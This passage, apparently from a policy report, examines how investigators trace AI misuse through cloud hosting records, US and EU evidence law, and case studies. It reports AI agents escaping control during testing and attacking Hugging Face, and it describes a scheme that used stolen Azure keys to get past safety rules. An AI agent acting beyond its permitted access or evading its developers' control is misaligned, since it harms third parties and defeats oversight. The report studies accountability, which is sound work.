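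Commenters disagreed about privacy. Some wanted to be sure the checks would comply with European and Californian privacy law. Many others wanted the rules to give US police easier access to the records of companies that register domain names, which European law had made harder to obtain. Commerce replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. The argument continued, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a 2024 objection by a technology policy institute that identity checks for cloud customers conflicted with other rules, including privacy rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that monitoring people's requests to a model raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training jobs does. An identity check alone is less intrusive than either kind of monitoring.

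Some commenters thought the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. Crowell & Moring reported a similar worry about the 2024 proposal, because US allies had not announced matching requirements. Other commenters said the checks would fail because capable attackers know how to get around them. The fake Claude accounts partly support this objection, but they also show that investigators can sometimes trace people who used false details.

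### Limiting the checks to very large customers

Heim and Egan (2023) restated their narrower scheme in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to Commerce. They recommend identity checks only for customers using enough advanced chips to exceed a high threshold, and they support starting at 10^26 operations. They filed the submission in December 2023, six weeks before the proposed rule, so they anticipated these objections but were not replying to the later comments.

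This would answer the objection about cost, because very few customers would qualify. Heim and Egan argue that controls based on existing billing data needn't intrude further on privacy. They share the worry about losing foreign customers, so they oppose a general ban on Chinese customers and want the United States to agree on similar rules with other countries.

To counter evasion, they propose that providers tell the government every six months how much computing power they have sold to each region, which might reveal a suspicious rise in smaller jobs. Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold, in case someone was dividing a large job among several companies. Private set intersection, a method for finding entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest, could limit what the providers learned about each other's customers.

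These measures suit Heim and Egan's purpose of monitoring the most powerful models, but they would barely help investigators find Reed. At the chip speed used earlier for matching training jobs, a job at the 10^26-operation threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, and Reed rented 80. At $3 per chip-hour, the threshold job costs about $208 million and his costs $240. The regional totals wouldn't help either, since they contain no names and his job would be far too small to notice.

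The threshold would miss most attacks as well. An attacker whose agent uses a vendor's model needs to rent only an ordinary machine with no AI chips. An attacker who instead rented one chip to run Reed's model for a week would use 168 chip-hours. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* also expresses doubt that even computation-heavy misuse, such as searching code for security flaws, would stand out to a cloud provider.

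Lowering the threshold enough to include Reed would bring back the original objections. A limit of 80 chip-hours would cover students, small companies and anyone who fine-tuned a model over a weekend. It would still miss an attacker who rented only an ordinary machine, and covering that attacker would require checks on every cloud customer.

A more practical minimum might be to require every customer, however small, to use a payment method from a company that has verified the payer's identity. Most customers already do this when they pay by bank card, so the provider wouldn't have to examine their passports. The provider could reserve full ownership checks for large customers, resellers and companies that it can't otherwise identify. Reed would then have to use his own card, borrow someone else's or steal one. A borrowed card would give investigators someone to question, but a stolen card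 or a stolen key would still lead them first to a victim.

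## Legal routes to a provider's records

US police may have to make three different legal demands to the same company to get Reed's name, his usage records and the files in his storage folder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, part of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, 2018), determines which demand they need for each kind of record. It requires stronger grounds for more revealing records.

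### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

A subpoena is the easiest demand to make. A prosecutor can issue one through a grand jury, and some agencies can issue their own, usually without asking a judge first. A subpoena covers a fixed list of details about a customer: name, address, session times and lengths, start date, type of service, means of payment, and any network address the provider temporarily assigned, such as one found in a victim's log.

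For other records that don't reveal content, police need a court order. They must show a judge specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it covers an unusual volume of records or would be too burdensome. Police don't have to tell the customer about a subpoena or order for records that don't reveal content.

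To obtain content, the government generally needs a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. The text of the Act still allows the government to obtain some content, including messages more than 180 days old, with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needs a warrant for the contents of email, and federal prosecutors have generally obtained warrants for content since then.

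The Act doesn't mention management logs, chip counters or model weights, so the table shows where they most plausibly fall.

| Record | Likely demand | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, assigned network addresses, sign-in times | Subpoena | None for the items on the list |
| Management log, chip-hours, power readings, network flow summaries | Court order | Very detailed measurements might need a warrant |
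| Times and sizes of requests to a model vendor | Court order | The same |
| File names and hashes | Court order or warrant | Both can reveal what a file contains |
| Training data, checkpoints, weights, text of requests and answers | Warrant | Whether weights are "contents" at all |

Investigators often have to make these demands in order, because they need the results of one to justify the next. Suppose they know only that Reed's account is among 400 that rented enough chips. That falls far short of probable cause to search any one of them. If they then learn through a subpoena that his email address matches the profile that posted the weights, they have a much better case for a warrant.

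A provider may also disclose records voluntarily in some situations. If it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, it can give the government records and content without waiting for a court. An attack that disables a hospital's equipment could easily qualify. The provider can also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, or disclose with a customer's consent. For example, if a thief used an accounting firm's key, the firm could let its vendor hand over the thief's requests, since they are in the firm's account.

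### Chip rental and the meaning of "contents"

The Act regulates two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets users send and receive messages, and a remote computing service offers the public "storage or computer processing services" over a communications network. Renting out chips by the hour fits the second definition well, even if the customer stores nothing permanently. A landlord who provides only floor space and electricity probably falls outside that definition, because the landlord doesn't process anything for the tenant. A company that runs a data centre for a single AI developer under a private contract might also fall outside it, because the company doesn't offer the service to the public.

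Records are usually easier to get from a company that the Act doesn't cover. The Act's restrictions on voluntary disclosure wouldn't apply, and a prosecutor could use an ordinary subpoena for usage records. The Constitution might still require a warrant for a customer's private files.

It is harder to decide whether weights are the contents of a communication. Uploading training data to a provider is a transfer of data, so the uploaded files fit the definition fairly easily. But Reed didn't upload his final weights, because the rented machine produced them. The Act also covers material that a remote computing service holds for a customer if it was "created by means of computer processing of communications" received from that customer. That phrase describes training on uploaded examples rather well, although Congress can't have had neural networks in mind.

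A prosecutor could reply that Reed's machine downloaded the base model from a public site, so most of the final file came from someone else. The prosecutor could also argue that a table of numbers has no meaning to communicate. The second argument seems weak, since one could say the same of a compressed photograph. Because the law is unsettled, a careful investigator would get a warrant, since a weaker demand could put the case's best evidence at risk.

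A model vendor processes the requests people send it on the customer's behalf, which looks like a remote computing service. But the Act protects content held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to read it for other purposes. A vendor whose terms let it train new models on customers' chats may not meet that condition. Police would still have good reason to get a warrant, since the Fourth Amendment might require one.

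### The Fourth Amendment and usage records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to telephone records in *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979. The police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a caller dialled, because callers knew that the telephone company received those numbers.

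In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had used a court order under the Stored Communications Act to get months of records showing where a suspect's mobile phone had been. The Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant. It reasoned that such records are deeply revealing and that people don't truly choose to share them, since a phone reports its location automatically and modern life is difficult without one.

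The government would rely on *Smith* for Reed's usage records. The provider recorded his eight chips and ten hours to bill him, and he must have known it was keeping track. Federal appeals courts have also repeatedly refused to protect network addresses. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, concludes that usage logs and records of purchased computing power probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment for the same reasons.

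Reed's lawyer would rely on *Carpenter* and argue that businesses now depend on cloud computing much as people depend on phones. But Reed deliberately rented his machine, whereas Carpenter's phone reported his location without any action on his part. One appeals court made a similar distinction when it refused to extend *Carpenter* to network addresses. A bill for ten hours of machine time also reveals very little about a person's private life.

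The lawyer would have a better argument about second-by-second measurements. Rahman and Tajdari could use chip counters to infer whether a machine was training a model, which an ordinary bill wouldn't show. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house to learn what was happening inside. The comparison is weaker for a rented server, because the Court relied heavily on the special protection of the home.

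Lu thinks encrypted files in the cloud deserve protection even though a third party stores them. Several courts and commentators have compared encryption to locking a container, which shows that the contents are private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputed this in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't give the writer a constitutional right to stop the police from translating a letter they obtained lawfully. Whichever view is right, a warrant to the provider is of little use if only the customer has the key.

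A demand that names no account raises another constitutional problem. Investigators might ask a provider for every account that rented eight chips in March, or ask a vendor to search all its customers' requests for one phrase. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe what the police will search, and by 2024 courts disagreed about warrants that name no account or person. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court allowed evidence from a search of all Google users' queries because the police had acted in good faith. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that warrants for every phone near a crime scene were unconstitutional. A search of a vendor's logs would be easier to defend if it covered a narrow time window and looked for a long random phrase, because it would expose few innocent customers.

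A foreign attacker may be unable to raise any of these objections. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreigner's property abroad when he had no substantial connection to the United States. The Stored Communications Act still limits what a provider can disclose about such a customer.

### Laws that make providers search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider that examines its own systems for business reasons doesn't violate it. But if a law forces the provider to search, a court may treat it as the government's agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to search for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are acting as private parties.

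Lu applies the same reasoning to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. A provider would have to report any large training job by a foreign customer that it knew about, but wouldn't have to search for such jobs, so it would probably remain a private party. A law that made providers inspect training data would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The large cloud companies don't appear to inspect such data now, so it would be hard to claim that they were doing so for their own purposes.

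Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two courts allowed it without a warrant, and one of them relied on the accuracy of the software, which compared the file's hash with those of known illegal images. That reasoning would apply poorly to a program that recognises training jobs, because three out of four flags were false in the earlier example of such a program.

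Providers could use their terms of service to try to get customers' consent. Some courts have accepted this when the terms clearly allowed the company to inspect files. Others, including the court in *Warshak*, have held that a company's right of access doesn't normally end the customer's privacy, just as a landlord's right to enter doesn't let the police search a flat. Lu found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's terms didn't say the companies would monitor customers' content for the police.

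A provider might also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, so a duty to report names and chip-hours would probably survive. A judgment about whether a model could help with cyberattacks is less clearly factual. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be unconstitutional because code is a form of expression. This is debatable, since such software also has a practical function. None of these objections would stop investigators from requesting records that a provider already keeps.

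### Lawsuits against unknown defendants

In the United States, the hospital can sue an unnamed person, usually called John Doe, without waiting for the police. It can then ask the court for permission to issue subpoenas before the defendant has appeared. Courts generally look for a plausible claim, a specific request and a real need for the information. If the judge agrees, the hospital can subpoena the cloud provider to find out who had the attacking machine's address at 03:09.

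The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of customer records to the government but lets a provider give them to anyone else, as long as they don't include content. This also helps companies compare account records with each other after an attack. The Act has no exception that lets a private party get content by subpoena, and courts have refused to create one. The hospital could therefore learn the customer's name but couldn't make the provider hand over the files on the machine. Once it knew the name, it could demand copies from the customer.

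A customer who wants to stay anonymous can ask the court to cancel the subpoena. Courts protect anonymous speech, and many require a plaintiff to produce evidence for its claim before they will let it identify an anonymous critic. Someone who broke into a hospital's network couldn't expect the same treatment, but a person who published model weights might have a stronger argument that publication was speech.

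Private claimants also have less power to preserve records, because only a government body can make the formal preservation request described earlier. The hospital can write to the provider or seek a court order, but a log kept for only 30 days may be deleted before a judge rules. Providers often notify customers about civil subpoenas, which gives a guilty customer time to delete files.

### The copyright subpoena

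Copyright owners have a quicker procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. An owner gives a court clerk a copy of its takedown notice, a proposed subpoena and a sworn statement that it will use the information it receives only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena. The owner doesn't need to file a lawsuit or get a judge's approval.

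A developer whose private model appeared on a download site might use this procedure to identify the uploader. The developer would first have to claim copyright in something the uploader copied. Copyright in model weights is uncertain because US law requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights' values. The claim would be stronger if the leak included the developer's software or documentation.

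Courts have also limited the use of these subpoenas. In 2003, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Verizon didn't have to answer one when it had only carried its customers' file-sharing traffic. A developer can therefore use a subpoena of this kind against a site that stores the leaked file, but probably not against the internet company that carried the upload. In 2022, a federal judge in California refused to enforce one against Twitter, partly to protect an anonymous user's speech. The hospital couldn't use one, because an attack on its network isn't copyright infringement.

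### Regulators and intelligence agencies

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the U.S. Code, an agency with a statutory subpoena power can get the basic list of customer details from a cloud provider. It can't get the intermediate court order for a purely civil case, because that order requires an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator may therefore be able to learn from the provider that a company held an account, but not get detailed records of how the company used it.

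A regulator can often avoid this problem by asking the developer for the records. If it suspected that a company had tested an agent carelessly, it could demand the company's own approvals, logs and invoices. The company could download its management log from the cloud provider if the log hadn't expired. This works much better against an established business than against someone like Reed, whom the regulator would have to find first.

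Intelligence agencies have separate powers. In investigations of international terrorism or foreign spying, the FBI can use a national security letter to get basic customer details from a communications company without a judge's approval. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel US companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures each year, but not each target.

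In April 2024, Congress extended Section 702 to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Critics objected that the wording was broad enough to cover many ordinary businesses, and it easily covers data centres. The same law set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, so later use depends on an extension by Congress or a yearly court approval that is still in force. The power would be more useful for investigating an attack by a foreign state's agents than for helping a hospital find an unknown criminal. Agencies may also prefer to keep what they learn secret, which limits its use in court.

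### Three ways to get records from abroad

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another country's government to collect evidence under that country's law. If German prosecutors want files from a US provider, the US Justice Department reviews their request and asks an American judge for a warrant. It can cover every kind of evidence, but it often takes months. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Justice Department and the EU's police agency, Europol, agree that the transatlantic system can't promptly handle the volume of requests for electronic evidence.

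The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that US authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. It also allowed agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to US providers. These agreements are limited to serious crime, and as another Lawfare article notes, the foreign police can't use them to target Americans. When that article appeared, only the agreements with the United Kingdom (in force since 2022) and Australia (since 2024) had taken effect, and talks with Canada were under way. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* notes that the agreements add to mutual legal assistance and don't replace it.

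The ban on targeting Americans is awkward when a request is meant to identify someone, because British police may not know whether the person behind an account is American until they have the records. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that a participant at a 2026 roundtable described the British agreement as heavily used and very valuable, but not the "silver bullet" its negotiators had expected. Microsoft supported the paper and took part in its discussions.

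The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one EU country send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

| Route | Who receives the demand | Time to respond | Main limits |
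|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | The other country's government | Often months | Depends on that government's help |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The provider | Depends on the order | Few countries, serious crime, no targeting of Americans |
| European Production Order | The provider's EU office or representative | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Criminal cases, covered services, conflicts with foreign law |

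### What a European order can cover

Like US law, the regulation treats some records as more sensitive than others. A prosecutor investigating any crime can order a provider to produce customer details, or network addresses needed only to identify a user. Orders for other traffic records or for content require a judge's approval. For these orders, the crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems, so the attack on the hospital would qualify.

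For traffic records and content, the authorities in the provider's EU country usually receive notice and have ten days to object. They can refuse on grounds that include legal privilege, a manifest breach of fundamental rights, or that the conduct isn't a crime in that country, as EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* explains. The provider sees only a certificate with limited information about the case. It may therefore be unable to spot legal or factual defects in the underlying order, as *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out.

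The regulation that the European Union (2023) adopted covers services that store or process users' data, but only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. The Irish government's guidance, gov.ie's *Definitions*, gives cloud hosting as an example. A provider that rents out both machines and storage is almost certainly covered, but one that rents out chips and wipes them after each job could argue that storage is incidental.

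It is also unclear whether these rules cover model vendors. A chat service that keeps old conversations for its users can reasonably be said to store data for them. But a vendor that answers requests from customers' software, and keeps the text for 30 days only to detect misuse, is storing it mainly for itself. If a court agreed, European police would have to use another route to get those requests.

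Many EU countries were late in passing the national laws that the system needs. In March 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of them. Ireland, where many US technology companies have their EU offices, passed its law only on 15 July. *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the day the regulation took effect. The regulation does not bind Denmark.

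### One request from a German hospital

Suppose the hospital attacked on 12 October is in Germany. The attacking machine's address belongs to a US cloud provider with an office in Ireland. The provider rented the machine to a reseller outside the EU, which rented it to the attacker.

On 14 October, the provider's Irish office receives a German prosecutor's order for the customer's details. The provider has until 24 October to answer, or eight hours if the attack still threatens patients. US law shouldn't stop it from answering, because the Stored Communications Act doesn't prohibit a provider from giving non-content records to a foreign government. The provider answers on time and correctly names the reseller.

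The request first stalls at the reseller. If the reseller sells to customers in the EU, the regulation may apply to it, and it should have appointed a representative there, but a small reseller may never have done so. If it sells only outside the EU, the regulation doesn't cover it, and the prosecutor has to ask the reseller's government for help. The reseller may delete its customer file while the two governments correspond.

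The prosecutor also wants the contents of the rented machine's disk, which the US provider still holds. A German judge approves a second order, and the Irish authorities receive notice. The provider objects that US law bars it from giving content to a foreign government without a CLOUD Act agreement, which the EU doesn't have. ZwillGen, a US law firm, advises providers to check for this conflict before they comply with a European order.

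A German court must then weigh the two countries' interests, their connections to the case and the consequences for the provider. The provider must preserve the data in the meantime. If the court upholds the order, the provider must choose between breaking US law and risking a penalty of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the court lifts the order, the prosecutor can seek the data through mutual legal assistance. DFRLab reports that participants in its roundtable expected great uncertainty about how courts would decide such cases, and that negotiations on an EU–US agreement were frozen for political reasons.

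A parallel American investigation may be the quickest way to get the disk. Because the provider is in the United States, the FBI could seek a warrant and then share the results with Germany through official channels. If lives were at risk, the provider could also give the content to US authorities voluntarily. The hospital also has a civil option, because a US statute lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a company there to produce evidence. The hospital might get account records this way, but the Act would still protect the content.

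### When a government refuses to help

The reseller's government may ignore or reject the request, perhaps to protect the attacker or because it does not regard the conduct as a crime. Some countries also forbid companies to cooperate directly. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval.

German and American courts can't send officers to search the reseller's premises, but they may have power over a related company. If the reseller belongs to a US firm that controls its records, a US court can order the firm to produce them. The court may consider the foreign law that forbids disclosure, but that law doesn't automatically excuse the firm. An independent reseller with no property or staff in the United States has little reason to obey a US order.

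Investigators would then have to work around the missing file. The US provider's logs might show the IP addresses from which someone controlled the machine, and one of those might belong to a company in a more cooperative country. The attacker may also have paid with a card from a European bank or used an email account in the United States. Prosecutors can also charge a suspect they can't arrest and wait for that person to travel. None of this helps if the reseller's customer file was the only record of the attacker's identity. The US provider can still shut down the machine without the foreign government's consent.

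## Cases in which investigators obtained hosting records

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme to make images with keys stolen from its customers. Ten weeks later, it named four people. The case is the closest precedent for tracing AI misuse through hosting records, though Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much those records contributed.

### Microsoft and the stolen Azure keys

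Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make images that broke its rules, including sexual images of celebrities. The keys belonged to real companies, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so the account records identified only the companies whose keys had been misused.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how the scheme worked. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which sent it to a relay. The relay passed the request to Azure through Cloudflare's network, with a stolen key attached, and saved the finished image on a machine with an AWS address in Virginia. Microsoft could therefore list websites, public code pages and an AWS machine, but it didn't know who was behind them.

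Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024, in a federal court in Virginia. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the company obtained a temporary restraining order that let it seize a domain and redirect the traffic to its own investigators. It also secured early discovery and the preservation of evidence where parts of the scheme were hosted. Microsoft had used early discovery before. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-10*, a 2017 case in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, the judge let it subpoena a list of companies for information that might help identify the defendants.

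After the filings became public in January 2025, people connected with the scheme started to expose each other. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces a forum post claiming that "Fiz", who allegedly controlled the de3u code, had leaked his real first name on two coding services. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with the same first name. On 11 January, someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that the person they wanted was "drago". CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes another message, whose writer accused a rival group of selling Azure access and offered more information.

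On 27 February, Microsoft named "Fiz", "Drago" and two other people. The four appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Microsoft said it identified "Fiz" through "investigation and discovery", but it didn't specify which host supplied which record. The leaked name and the tips may have helped as much as any subpoena.

Microsoft was also the model vendor, so unlike most victims, it could save the logs itself as soon as it noticed the misuse. The hospital in the earlier example would have had to persuade a vendor to save them. Microsoft normally kept the text of Azure OpenAI requests for up to 30 days. The earliest requests in the complaint date from 26 July, so their text would ordinarily have expired by 25 August, nearly four months before the lawsuit.

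The effort only partly succeeded. The amended complaint describes 13 people and names four, all of whom allegedly supplied tools or access. Microsoft had also identified someone in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It knew one alleged supplier in Austria by an alias. It didn't name any of the seven alleged users. It knew four only by their aliases and described the other three by the countries where they appeared to live: Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

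In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, reports that the company cut off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment or arrest, so the allegations against the four appear to remain unproven. In another case on the list, Microsoft and a partner seized 240 domains in November 2024 from a group selling phishing kits, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

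Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys without needing any names. It says the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024, which was three months before it filed its lawsuit.

### Twitter's leaked source code

In March 2023, Twitter discovered that someone had posted parts of its source code on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Twitter knew the uploader's username, FreeSpeechEnthusiast, but not who the person was. The account had done almost nothing else on the site.

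On 24 March, Twitter sent GitHub a takedown notice and asked a federal court in California for the kind of copyright subpoena described in the previous section. GitHub removed the code the same day. Twitter wanted the uploader's name, address, telephone number, email address, social media details and IP addresses, and any billing information the user had provided. It also asked for identifying information about anyone who had downloaded or changed the code.

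The court clerk signed the subpoena on 28 March and gave GitHub until 3 April to respond. That deadline was ten days after the request.

Twitter hasn't publicly named the uploader, and there is no public account of what GitHub handed over. Twitter may have identified someone and settled privately, or GitHub may have had only a disposable email address and a relay's IP address. News reports said the code had been public for months before Twitter noticed, so some logs may already have expired.

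If a developer's private weights appeared on a download site, the developer would start with much the same information as Twitter had, a file and a username, but would have a weaker copyright claim.

### The Capital One intrusion

Investigators can trace an intruder quickly when the intruder makes a mistake, as in the Capital One case. On 17 July 2019, a stranger emailed the American bank to warn that some of its data appeared to have leaked, and linked to a file on GitHub. The link contained the full name of Paige Thompson, a software engineer who had worked for Amazon.

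The file listed commands for copying data from Capital One's storage at AWS. The bank tried the commands, confirmed that they worked, and then found matching activity from March in its own logs. The intruder had connected through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, and through a commercial service with a similar purpose, so the addresses alone would have been of little help.

The logs confirmed the intrusion, but Thompson's name came from the GitHub page. FBI agents also found her CV on a linked page at another code-hosting service, and posts about the stolen data under an alias she used elsewhere. They searched her home with a warrant and arrested her on 29 July, 12 days after the email. A jury convicted her in June 2022. The judge sentenced her to time served and probation, but in 2025 an appeals court threw out that sentence as too light.

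The bank's own logs also mattered. The key commands dated from 22 March, 117 days before the tip. AWS's standard event history covers only 90 days, so Capital One must have kept its own logs for longer. With only the default history, investigators would still have had Thompson's name and the file, but they would have found it harder to prove that anyone had used the commands against the bank.

Stealing a model from a cloud account could leave very similar evidence. The developer's logs would show someone reading the weight files, and the thief might boast about the theft or post the commands. If the thief did neither, investigators would be left with the hidden addresses.

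### A warrant for a ChatGPT user's data

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported what it called the first known US federal warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Department of Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of a group of dark-web sites for child sexual abuse images. They had been investigating since 2019.

The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and he pasted in some of his prompts and the answers. The prompts were harmless. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In the warrant, which a court in Maine unsealed, investigators asked OpenAI for information about the person who had entered these prompts, including other conversations, names, addresses and payment details. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

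Although nobody had planted the prompts, they served much the same purpose as the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but far fewer would have entered both prompts and received those exact answers.

However, the agents didn't need OpenAI's records to identify a suspect. The administrator had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Those and other personal details led the agents to a man with links to the US military, whom prosecutors charged. OpenAI's records might help confirm that he was the administrator, but the case doesn't show that the records alone could have identified him. It is also unclear how long OpenAI took to respond.

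Investigators can sometimes get a suspect's chatbot conversations from the suspect's own devices instead of from the vendor. In the case against a man accused of starting a fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors cited an image he had made with ChatGPT and said the evidence came from his devices. Investigators had already identified him by then, but they would still need the vendor's help if they had only an anonymous prompt.

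### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

When state officials wanted records about the Hugging Face intrusion, they already knew which developer to ask, because OpenAI had announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents were responsible. On 3 August, Alabama and 14 other states sent the company a letter, which Iowa's attorney general has published. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) reports that the states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it was running them responsibly.

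The date of the letter may have mattered because the earliest action Hugging Face recovered took place on 9 July. A log of it kept for 30 days would have expired on 8 August, five days after the states wrote. OpenAI may keep its internal test logs for longer, and a company that expects to be sued generally has to save relevant evidence anyway. The letter made it harder for OpenAI to claim later that it hadn't known the records would be needed.

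Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), he requested "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information". His office is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws. Marshall's announcement presents the subpoena as Alabama's own, so the 14 other states appear to have joined only the letter.

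The investigation has no public outcome yet, and Novaknown notes that opening one is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Other legal action has followed. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September on a separate lawsuit, which OpenAI calls meritless. California has also sued, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 17 November 2026).

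Most of the evidence in these disputes is in OpenAI's own files, not a cloud provider's. The subpoena is therefore a precedent for investigating a company's blame after the agents have been traced to it. It doesn't show that an attorney general could have discovered which company's agents were responsible.

### The missing case

No investigator is publicly known to have used hosting records to identify who trained a harmful model. In the cases above, investigators were looking for people who stole keys, code or data, for a user of a model, or for evidence of a known company's conduct. None of them started with a model's weights and found the account used to train it.

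Known cases may be rare partly because few people have tried to trace a model through hosting records. Publishing a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests isn't necessarily a crime, so police may have no grounds to demand records. The person who fine-tuned the model may also have published it under their own name, leaving little need to trace them. When a model's origin does matter to a company, the company often already has a suspect.

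In one such dispute, Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account after deciding to leave for OpenAI, and that another employee copied code before moving there. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that identifying the employees wasn't enough. A judge dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the material. She gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint.

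xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. It obtained an order keeping him from working there until it could confirm that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Since he never started work, there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

If xAI's claims had survived, the company would have had to connect particular stolen files to a finished model. A cloud provider's log might show when someone uploaded the files, but not whether the files influenced another company's training months later. Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote the Beck Reed Riden analysis, thinks that might be impossible to prove without the other company's training data, weights and development history.

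Courts have accepted indirect evidence in similar disputes. In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won an early order against a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide employee left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed that ability independently that quickly. In a 2015 case, a court let a software company's claims proceed because a competitor's product had the same odd bugs. Zhang and colleagues reason similarly when they test whether two language models share unusual wrong answers.

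Usage records could support an argument like WeRide's. Suppose a company says it trained a model from scratch, which would have taken 58,000 chip-hours, but its records from every provider add up to only 5,000. Unless it had its own chips, it probably got most of the weights from somewhere else. Using hosting records to disprove a known company's account is easier than searching every provider's customers for an unknown developer.

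### Why some traces succeeded

For each of the five main cases, the table shows what investigators knew when they began looking for records and how far they could trace the source using those records.

| Case | Known at first | Records sought and legal route | Time taken | Was a person named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Websites, code pages and an AWS address | Hosts' records, through early discovery in a lawsuit | 10 weeks from the lawsuit to the first names | Yes, 4 of the 13 people described |
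| Twitter, 2023 | A GitHub username | GitHub's account records, through a copyright subpoena | 10 days from the request to GitHub's deadline | Not publicly |
| Capital One, 2019 | A GitHub page with a name in its address | The bank's own logs, then a warrant to search a home | 12 days from the tip to the arrest | Yes, and a jury convicted her |
| ChatGPT user, 2025 | Prompts and their answers | OpenAI's user data, through a warrant | Unclear | Yes, but from other evidence |
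| Alabama, 2026 | The developer's identity | OpenAI's documents, through a state subpoena | 34 days from OpenAI's announcement to the subpoena | OpenAI was already known |

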